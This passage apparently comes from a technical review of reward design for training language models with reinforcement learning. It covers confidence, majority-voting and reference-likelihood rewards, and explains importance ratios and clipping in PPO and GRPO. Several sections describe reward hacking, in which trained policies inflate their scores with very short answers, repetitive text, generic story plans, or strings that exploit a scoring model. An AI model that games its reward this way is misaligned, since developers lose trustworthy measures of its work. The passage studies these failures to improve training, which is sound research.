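The results extend to somewhat larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and kept quality about level, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the verifier reward alone beat them in 14. However, the single-bound tests and the comparison of KL penalties cover only Qwen3-1.7B. A language model assigned the quality scores, and it may miss some flaws in the text.

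### Rewarding the model's own confidence

In both of these studies, a frozen model computed the likelihood. A larger group of methods uses the current policy instead, on the theory that a model is more likely to be right when it is confident, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a few tokens or answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards, none of which used the correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no instruction training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the formulas, $p_t$ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the response, $H$ is entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

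| Reward | Formula | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|
| probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | very short answers |
| trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T} \sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | repetition |
| token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T} \sum_t H(p_t)$ | repetition |
| self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | gradual decline |
| majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | gradual decline |

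Rewarding a model for the probability of its own text leads to short answers because every extra token lowers that probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets about 0.00003. A policy trained on this reward can gain far more by leaving out its reasoning than by improving it.

The two entropy rewards are averages over tokens, so predictable padding raises them, and repetition supplies such padding. (Despite its name, the trajectory-level reward is just the mean log-probability of the response.)

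He and colleagues suggest that correcting for length would probably fix the short answers. But the length-corrected probability reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks responses in the same order as the trajectory-level reward. Since the trajectory-level reward led to repetition, correcting for length seems likely to replace short answers with repetitive ones.

Majority voting compares only the final answers, so predictable filler does not raise the reward. Self-certainty does score every token, and He and colleagues attribute its slower decline to a gentler incentive than direct maximisation of probability. Accuracy still fell under both rewards in longer training.

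### How agreement with itself sharpens a policy

Majority voting is the easiest of the five to analyse. Let $p_k$ be the share of the policy's responses that end in the most common answer at round $k$. Suppose that each round maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, which charges for drift from the policy at the start of that round. He and colleagues show that exact maximisation would multiply the odds of the most common answer by a constant factor:

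$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1 - p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta} \, \frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a share of 40% would become 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the share grows the same way whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

Actual training goes only part of the way in each round, so the theorem further assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout and that its share increases in every round. The share then converges to 1, according to the theorem. The second assumption may not be enough to guarantee this, because a share could increase forever and still level off below 1.

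The predicted pattern appeared in experiments on four problems, with 1,024 responses per round. On every problem, the most common answer's share of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to more than 98% after 50 rounds.

The penalty's effect also depends on which policy it measures drift from. In the theorem, this is the latest policy in each round, so the odds can grow without limit. A penalty on the reference ratio always measures drift from the original policy, so it would apply the factor only once and cap the share at 64% in the example. At common settings this cap is too high to help. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{100}$ and the cap is practically 100%.

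According to the theorem, the policy ends up giving only one answer but keeps the original variety of ways to reach it. Sharpening towards a majority answer therefore doesn't explain loops, which come from the rewards that score individual tokens. He and colleagues argue that these rewards also sharpen the policy, but towards predictable text, which need not contain any particular answer.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

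He et al. found that early in training, the majority-voting reward worked as well as a reward based on correct answers, and sometimes better, on three sets of competition problems. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on those problems fell. The reward also agreed less and less often with the correct answers.

Varying the sampling temperature, the update batch size, the number of responses per problem and the strength of the KL penalty changed when the decline began, but it eventually occurred under almost every setting. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

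Results from training on single problems suggest why. He et al. used the trajectory-level reward on 25 problems, one at a time. For 22 of them, the policy's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the policy only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. A model whose most probable answers are mostly right at the start can therefore improve at first by giving those answers more consistently.

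Confidence rewards have a similar effect on programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems. They tested four rewards: self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and probability disparity, which is the average gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at each position.

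The token-level entropy reward gave the best early result, 16.6% accuracy on new problems after 30 steps. Training with real program tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps and did not collapse. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The confidence rewards made the policy more confident in its wrong programs as well as its right ones, so confidence became a poorer guide to correctness as training continued.

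Jin and colleagues give two accounts of how response length changed. In their main results, all four rewards shorten responses from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or less by step 100. In an appendix, they describe three of the four, with the same settings, as ending near the maximum of 8,192 tokens. Either outcome is possible with these rewards, because an average over tokens favours predictable text of any length.

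Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, a charge on the reference ratio, changed the final accuracy as follows.

| Reward | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| self-certainty | 9.3% at step 200 | 13.0% at step 80 |
| token-level entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| trajectory-level entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% |

The apparent benefit for self-certainty is hard to interpret, because the run without the penalty lasted much longer. For trajectory-level entropy, the penalty gave the best final accuracy of any setting tested, and for probability disparity it came within 0.1 percentage points of the best. In both cases, it improved on the run without the penalty by less than one percentage point. Accuracy in all four runs with the penalty peaked between 15.0% and 16.0% and then declined. Their responses still shrank to between 1,000 and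 1,500 tokens, so the penalty slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### When confidence rewards help

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting for 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The KL divergence from the original policy reached only 0.057 with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. They suggest that a small set lets the policy memorise its answers without changing its general behaviour.

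This makes confidence rewards more suitable for test-time training, in which developers train a model on the problems they want it to solve, without the answers. With 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. When Jin and colleagues used 279 programming problems, however, accuracy fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty, and responses became much shorter after about 70 steps with all four rewards. The two results may be consistent, since 279 lies between the numbers of problems at which He and colleagues saw stable training and collapse.

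Some of the early improvement may have little to do with the reward. He et al. chose 32 problems for which the most common answer was nearly always wrong, and trained the model to agree with that answer. Accuracy on other competition problems still improved. Jin et al. gave their 1.5-billion-parameter model random rewards, and in one setting it reached 15.2% on new programming problems, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward. This may be because early training mainly teaches the model to present its answers in the expected format.

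Training with a confidence reward can also work better than training with program tests. On one set of programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% when trained with self-certainty and 34.6% when trained with tests. The advantage lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the scores were almost level, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Model size alone doesn't explain this exception, because the confidence rewards failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in the same study.

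Developers could also use confidence rewards for a short time and then switch to a reward that checks correctness. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to program tests after 50 steps, accuracy reached 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from the start. The early phase required fewer tests but gave no lasting benefit. When they switched after 105 steps, accuracy reached only 12.0%, and 40 further steps could not repair the damage.

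He et al. propose using the collapse as a measurement. They trained seven models with majority voting and recorded the step at which the reward's agreement with the correct answers fell below 1%. Models that reached this point later tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, which is puzzling because it measures the reward's agreement with those answers.

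## Is it safer to reward the likelihood of a fixed answer?

A policy rewarded for the likelihood of a reference answer can't raise its score by choosing more predictable text to be scored, because the answer is fixed. The policy writes a chain of thought, the training program appends the answer from the dataset, and the reward is the probability the policy then assigns to that answer. A loop in the chain of thought raises the reward only if it makes the answer more probable.

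The design needs no verifier, so developers can also use it for proofs, stories and other answers that a program can't check. It protects against loops in the scored text. With long answers, however, the policy often stops reasoning, and some shortcuts remain.

### Probabilities and logarithms

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the chain of thought and $a^\star$ the reference answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes VeriFree, a method whose reward is $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$, the probability the policy gives the reference answer. This equals the average score the policy would get if it sampled many answers after the same chain of thought and earned 1 for each exact match and 0 otherwise. Computing the probability directly avoids the randomness of sampling those answers.

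Suppose the reference answer has 100 tokens. Each token has a probability of 0.5 after a weak chain of thought and 0.6 after a better one. Four common rewards compare as follows.

| Reward | Formula | Weak chain | Better chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability (VeriFree) | $\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | $7 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| log-probability | $\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$ | −69.3 | −51.1 |
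| mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^\star \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$ | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| mean probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^\star \rvert} \sum_t \pi_\theta(a^\star_t \mid x, z, a^\star_{<t})$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The better chain makes the answer about 80 million times more probable, yet the first reward rises by less than $10^{-22}$, so an update proportional to that difference has almost no effect. The other three rewards are clearly higher for the better chain.

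### With short answers, most versions work

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues tested all four rewards on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (theorems with proofs), have long answers.

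They also trained models in two ordinary ways for comparison. One was reinforcement learning with a verifier reward for an exact match. The other was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to give the reference answer immediately, without a chain of thought. These are the results for Llama on MATH, with 32 responses per problem in each round of reinforcement learning:

| Training | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampling | Perplexity of the reference answer |
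|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.13% | 10.77% | 67.29 |
| verifier reward | 42.74% | 41.36% | 13.87 |
| probability | 44.19% | 41.39% | 7.14 |
| mean probability | 43.95% | 38.38% | 2.95 |
| log-probability | 43.30% | 34.66% | 2.21 |
| mean log-probability | 43.66% | 34.83% | 2.25 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 14.43% | 10.00% | 2.63 |

Under greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards did slightly better than the verifier reward here, beating it in 14 of 16 comparisons across both models and both mathematics datasets. With only 4 responses per problem, they beat it in 7 of 16, so the two approaches seem about equal overall.

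The logarithm matters when the model samples its answers. Suppose the policy has two candidate answers, each equally likely to be right. If it puts nearly all its probability on one, the reference answer might get a probability of 0.99 when that choice is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. If it splits its probability evenly, the reference answer gets 0.49 either way. The average probability is almost the same, at 0.496 and 0.49, but the average log-probability is −3.46 in the first case and −0.71 in the second. A log-probability reward therefore trains the policy to spread its probability over plausible answers, which is roughly the opposite of sharpening. Sampling then picks a wrong answer more often, while greedy decoding still finds the best one.

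*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared a log-probability reward with a right-or-wrong reward on a wider mixture of training questions. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks was nearly the same, at 31.49% and 31.48%. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, the log-probability reward did better, with 36.37% against 34.56%.

### With long answers, the reasoning disappears

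The next table gives the results for Qwen on NuminaProof. It includes JEPO, a method that scores a whole group of chains together by the logarithm of the average probability they give to the reference answer. (Another variant, NOVER, builds its reward from per-token perplexities, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test it.)

| Training | Mean log-probability of the reference proof | Length of the chain of thought, in tokens |
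|---|---|---|
| none | −1.184 | 225.6 |
| probability | −1.186 | 225.2 |
| mean probability | −1.022 | 10.0 |
| log-probability | −1.017 | 5.3 |
| mean log-probability | −1.024 | 9.0 |
| JEPO | −1.022 | 14.1 |
| supervised fine-tuning | −1.017 | 5.0 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other rewards raised the likelihood of the reference proofs, but only to the level of supervised fine-tuning, and left almost no reasoning. The lengths include formatting tokens, so a length of 5 tokens means the chain of thought is empty. Results were similar with Llama and on Alpaca.

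The gradient of the log-probability reward shows how the score can rise without any help from the reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first term makes useful chains of thought more probable. The second makes the reference answer more probable after whatever chain the policy wrote, as supervised fine-tuning does. Although the answer's wording is fixed, training changes the policy that scores it.

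This doesn't explain why the chains became shorter. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems before training. Among chains for the same problem, the reference answer tended to have a higher log-probability after shorter ones, so training favoured them from the start. On the mathematics problems with short answers, the chains also shrank at first under the log-probability rewards, but they later recovered. The researchers can't fully explain the difference, but one of their suggestions is that a long answer gives the model enough room to reason internally while it writes.

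They tried to preserve the reasoning in three ways:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the chains longer but lowered the log-probability of the reference answers.
- A penalty for each token by which a chain fell short of a minimum, set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same two effects.
- Training the model beforehand to give reference answers after its own chains of thought kept the chains at about 100 to 200 tokens. The final score still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

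Longer training may change this result. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the JEPO team trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches, and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers. All of these comparisons measure the likelihood of reference answers, which is weak evidence of whether the model's own proofs are correct.

### Paying only for the improvement

Several methods subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the reasoning, so that an easy answer earns little:

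$$r(z) = \log \pi(a^\star \mid x, z) - \log \pi(a^\star \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi(a^\star \mid x, z)}{\pi(a^\star \mid x)}$$

Unlike the importance ratio and the reference ratio, this ratio does not limit how far the policy drifts. The following examples use invented probabilities.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the answer without it | With it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France | "France is in Europe." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
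| 17 × 24 | "340 + 68" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| 17 × 24 | "This needs care." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 17 × 24 | "340 + 58" | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |

If the reward were the plain probability, the pointless remark about France would score highest, but with the baseline, only the correct step in the multiplication gets any reward.

In many training algorithms, though, subtracting the baseline has no effect. GRPO and similar methods compare each response with others for the same prompt, which all share the same baseline, so it cancels out. For the three multiplication chains, subtracting the mean gives 2.46, −0.43 and −2.04 for both the rewards and the plain log-probabilities.

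*RLP* rewards thoughts for improving next-token prediction, and uses a moving-average baseline partly to prevent reward hacking. It argues that a frozen baseline would end up too far from the current model, while one with no lag would push the reward towards zero. But *RLP* also subtracts the mean reward of all the thoughts sampled at the same position in the text. According to its published formulas, this cancels the baseline out of every update, so the baseline can't be what protects the training.

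The method still worked well. On a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.03% after this training, compared with 30.85% after ordinary next-token training on the same text and 30.32% with neither. In a separate set of runs, adding a KL penalty lowered the average from 42.17% to about 41.4%. The reasoning may have survived partly because *RLP*, unlike the experiments on proofs, updates the model only on the tokens of its thoughts, which leaves out the term that directly makes the reference text more probable.

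### Plans for the next chapter of a novel

A baseline does affect training if the reward has fixed thresholds. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used such a reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan the next chapter of a book. Their method, VR-CLI, measures how much a plan $z$ reduces the perplexity of the real next chapter $y$, given a summary of the story and other notes $x$:

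$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x, z)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. A frozen copy of the original model computes both perplexities, so the policy can't raise its reward by learning the chapters. It has to write plans that help the frozen copy predict them.

The training data came from 22 recent books. The frozen copy wrote chapters for four other books, and people who worked in creative writing compared the chapters in pairs. They preferred chapters based on trained plans to chapters written without a plan, with an estimated probability of 76.5%. They also preferred them to chapters based on the untrained model's plans, with an estimated probability of 64.7%, but that margin could easily be chance with about 20 comparisons. The perplexity improvement had a correlation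 of only 0.33 with the judges' preferences, so it is a weak proxy for quality.

In a later study, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) found that the same reward led to repetitive reasoning and turned the plans into generic writing advice, such as a remark that the chapter is interesting. The policy couldn't alter the chapter, but it could raise its reward by writing a plan that made almost any chapter slightly easier to predict.

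Their repair subtracts the improvement that the same plan brings to a randomly chosen chapter $y'$ from another book:

$$R = I(x, y, z) - \gamma \, I(x, y', z)$$

If $\gamma$, the weight on the second term, is 1, generic advice that improves both chapters by 1.5% gets a reward of 0, while a specific plan that improves the real chapter by 2% and the other chapter by 0.2% gets 1.8. With the new reward, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the final plans, but only from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning before them. The wording became more varied, though the plans were not necessarily better.

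### Extreme tokens and stated answers

A few badly predicted tokens can also dominate the score. Ranard (2026) studied this in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, using 1,363 equations from 138 recent papers in physics and mathematics. A language model read part of a paper and the start of an equation, then wrote a forecast of the rest. A second, frozen model read the forecast and assigned a probability to the equation's true ending.

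When a forecast matched the true ending for several tokens, the scoring model gave a high probability to the match continuing. It then gave any later difference an extremely low probability, even a change of order such as $B + A$ instead of $A + B$. Suppose a good forecast gives nine of the ending's ten tokens a probability of 0.95 and the tenth a probability of one in a million. Its mean log-probability is −1.43, which is worse than the −1.20 the ending would get if every token had a probability of 0.3. Ranard therefore set a minimum of −2 for each token's log-probability, which raises the good forecast's score to −0.25 and leaves the other at −1.20.

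Piao and Park encounter a similar problem in the chain of thought. Besides the log-probability reward, they give each reasoning token extra or reduced credit, depending on how much more probable it becomes when the prompt contains the answer. They limit extreme values of this credit because a few unusual tokens could otherwise dominate training.

A chain of thought can also state the answer. If it ends with "so the answer is 408", the policy will give 408 a very high probability whether the working before it was sound, wrong or missing. A verifier that checks only the final answer has the same weakness. A log-probability reward discourages random guessing because it penalises wrong guesses, but the model needs no reasoning to give an answer it has memorised or can copy from the prompt.

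In Ranard's test, stating the answer counts as success, because the forecasting model can't see the true ending. He worried instead about shortcuts that raise the score without forecasting anything, such as repeating nearby text from the paper. To control for this, he compared each forecast with an equal amount of the preceding text. Forecasts from all the models he tested beat this control on average.

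Another shortcut is to make the scoring model better at predicting equations in general. To imitate this, Ranard trained the scoring model to predict endings from the context alone and tested it on papers it had not seen. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still gave better scores than this trained model achieved without a forecast. Forecasts from the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did not, so much of their apparent benefit might be available without real forecasting.

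Ranard did not train any forecasting model on the score. Reinforcement learning could still find strings that exploit a particular scoring model, or that combine a genuine forecast with wording that inflates its score.

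## Why do training objectives divide by the sampling policy's probability?

Whatever the reward, most training algorithms for language models use the importance ratio to turn it into changes to the policy. This ratio divides the current policy's probability by the sampling policy's, to correct for slightly outdated samples. Many algorithms also limit the ratio to discourage large changes to the policy on any one batch.

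### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward of the policy's responses. For one prompt, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. A program can't sum over every possible response, so it has to estimate the gradient from samples. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, which allows us to write

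$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last sum is an average over responses from the current policy. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) therefore samples a response and moves the parameters in proportion to its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, which turns it into an advantage, usually makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

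The aim is still a high average reward. The logarithm appears because the gradient of a response's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability. The division compensates for how often the response is sampled. A response with probability 0.2 makes up a fifth of the samples, and each time it appears the update divides by 0.2. Over many samples the frequency and the division cancel, leaving the gradient of the average reward.

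### Samples from an older policy

The cancellation fails when the samples come from an older policy. Suppose the sampling policy gave a response a probability of 0.2 and training has since raised it to 0.4. The response still makes up a fifth of the batch, but REINFORCE now divides by 0.4, so the response has half the influence it should have. Dividing by the sampling policy's probability, 0.2, gives it the correct weight.

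The general correction rewrites an average over the current policy as an average over samples from the old one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, A(y)$$

Importance sampling uses samples from an old policy to estimate the current policy's average reward, weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time and the current policy 30%, then about 20 of 100 old samples will be correct. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, weighting each correct sample by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, gives the current policy's average reward, about 0.3. The method works only if the old policy gives some probability to everything the current one might write.

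Generating samples is slow, so developers usually generate a large batch, divide it into smaller ones and update the policy after each. By the second small batch, the policy has already changed from the one that generated the samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause of mismatch. Separate programs often handle sampling and training, and they can compute different probabilities even with identical parameters.

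For long responses, the ratio for the whole text is too unstable to use directly. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the response becomes about 17,000 times more probable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that practical programs therefore usually compute a separate ratio for each token:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

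Correcting with token ratios is an approximation. It accounts for the choice of each token but ignores changes in how often the policy would produce the text before it. Suppose the only correct response has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and an update raises both to 0.6. The response's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. Both token ratios are 1.2, so the predicted gain is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.10. If both tokens reached a probability of 1, the true gain would be 0.75 but the predicted gain only 0.50. Token ratios are reliable only while the policy stays close to the one that generated the samples.

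### The first step and later steps

We can now compare two objectives for a sampled token with advantage $A_t$. The log objective is $A_t \log \pi_\theta$, which REINFORCE uses, and the ratio objective is $A_t r_t$. The old policy's probability is a fixed number during the update, so the gradient of the ratio is

$$\nabla_\theta r_t = r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

as *iGRPO* (2026) sets out in its derivation. On the first step after sampling, the two policies are the same and $r_t$ is 1. The two objectives then have identical gradients, and the division has no effect on the update.

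From the second step onwards, the ratio acts as a weight on each token's log-probability gradient. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) proves this for GRPO, where all the tokens in a response share one advantage. A token whose probability has risen by 15% since sampling gets a weight of 1.15, and one whose probability has fallen by 10% gets 0.9. In a well-rewarded response, the ratio therefore strengthens the upward push on tokens whose probability has already risen, so something else has to limit the increase.

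Computing the ratio also takes memory and time. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) raises the possibility of dropping it when training makes only a few updates per batch, such as four.

### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) worked out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* how far a policy could safely move on one batch. Building on Kakade and Langford (2002), they proved a lower bound on the new policy's average reward. The bound is the reward predicted by the ratio objective, minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies across all situations. An update that raises this bound is certain to improve the policy if the advantage estimates are exact.

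The constant in the theorem would allow only very small steps. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the ratio objective while keeping an average divergence below a chosen limit $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy this condition. The divergence here measures how much the policy has changed since the current batch was sampled, so it resets to zero with each new batch. The KL penalty in earlier examples usually measured change since the start of training.

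Qi and colleagues adapted the theory to language models. Let $T$ be the maximum length of a response, $\xi$ the largest possible reward, and $D$ the most probability that an update moves between tokens at any one position. One of their bounds limits the error in the predicted improvement to

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2$$

For a 1,000-token response and a maximum reward of 1, keeping this below 0.1 requires $D$ to be less than about 0.0002. If a token's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the change of 0.04 is about 200 times that limit. The theory gives a good reason to keep updates small, but it doesn't guarantee that updates of the usual size will improve the policy.

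### Clipping the ratio

TRPO needs a fairly complicated calculation for every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler objective:

$$L_t = \min\big(r_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.2 when the old policy sampled it, the interval corresponds to current probabilities from 0.16 to 0.24. The table compares the objectives for that token. Training adjusts the policy to increase each objective.

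| Advantage | Current probability | Log objective | Unclipped ratio objective | PPO objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 0.24 | −1.43 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| +1 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| +1 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.20 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 1.83 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| −1 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −0.0005 | −0.80 |

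When the advantage is positive, the log objective and the unclipped ratio objective both keep rising until the token's probability reaches 1. PPO's objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.24, so it provides no incentive to raise the probability further.

When the advantage is negative, the log objective grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The ratio objective can't rise above zero, even without clipping, so the division removes the unlimited gain. PPO's clipped objective stops rising earlier, once the probability falls to 0.16.

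Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* why the unlimited gain matters mainly for old samples. If the policy generates a new batch before every update, a response that has become improbable will rarely appear in it. An old batch still contains the response, however improbable it has become, and each pass through the batch lowers its probability further. Eventually this can damage the whole model.

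A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 doesn't prevent this problem, because subtracting the mean reward for the prompt gives wrong answers a negative advantage whenever some answers are right.

### Why the formula takes a minimum

Clipping alone would block some useful updates. An update for one token also changes the probabilities of others, because they share the model's parameters. Suppose that the probability of a token with an advantage of +1 has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 as a side effect. Its ratio is 0.5, which clipping would replace with 0.8. Because the clipped value is constant, its gradient would be zero, and the token's own term in the objective would not push its probability back up. PPO keeps the gradient by taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values, which here is the unclipped 0.5.

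The same applies to a token with an advantage of −1 whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Its ratio is 2.5, and the formula takes the smaller of −2.5 and −1.2, which is −2.5, so the update continues to push the probability down.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | pushes up | pushes up | no push |
| negative | no push | pushes down | pushes down |

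PPO ignores a change in the ratio beyond the interval when the change would improve the objective, and counts it when it would make the objective worse. Schulman and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate.

PPO's formula does not cap the ratio when the advantage is negative, so a token whose ratio has reached 10 gets ten times the usual weight. Le Roux and colleagues warn that, with plain importance sampling, a single excessive ratio on a badly rewarded response can do substantial damage.

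Clipping does not set a hard limit in the other cases either. Every ratio is 1 on the first step, so clipping does not limit that step, however large it is. Later updates for other tokens can also move a clipped token's probability further from its old value.

### How GRPO uses the formula

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, applies PPO's formula to every token. It differs mainly in how it calculates the advantage. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how good each partial response is, which GRPO's comparison within a group makes unnecessary. Its objective is the average over the group's responses of

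$$\frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big[ \min\big(r_{i,t} A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ indexes the responses, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The objective contains both safeguards: the clipped importance ratio $r_{i,t}$ and a KL penalty for drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

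*DeepSeekMath* used only one update after each round of sampling in its experiment, so the importance ratios stayed at 1 and clipping apparently had no effect. The 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. Other restraints did apply, including a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 and a low learning rate.

### Does clipping keep repeated updates stable?

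Schulman and colleagues report that taking several steps on the log objective with the same samples often causes "destructively large policy updates". They don't publish those results, but describe them as similar to or worse than results with an unclipped ratio.

They did publish a comparison of ratio objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks. They ran each method three times on every task and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The best setting for each kind of limit scored as follows:

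| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| ratio with no limit | −0.39 |
| ratio with clipping, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| ratio with an adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| ratio with a fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |

The KL penalties here measure change from the sampling policy. Dividing by the old probability was clearly not enough without a limit on the ratio. The average score without a limit was negative, partly because the method did far worse than random on one task, in which a simulated animal learns to run. Clipping scored 0.76 with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and 0.70 with $\epsilon$ at 0.3, so the choice of interval mattered, though much less than having one. Schulman and colleagues also tried clipping the logarithm of the ratio and found it no better.

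The robots' policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence of how large language models behave. Le Roux and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The log objective made the model substantially worse as the samples became more out of date. With PPO, the model avoided that decline but stopped improving, probably because clipped samples have no gradient, so an old batch contributes less and less.

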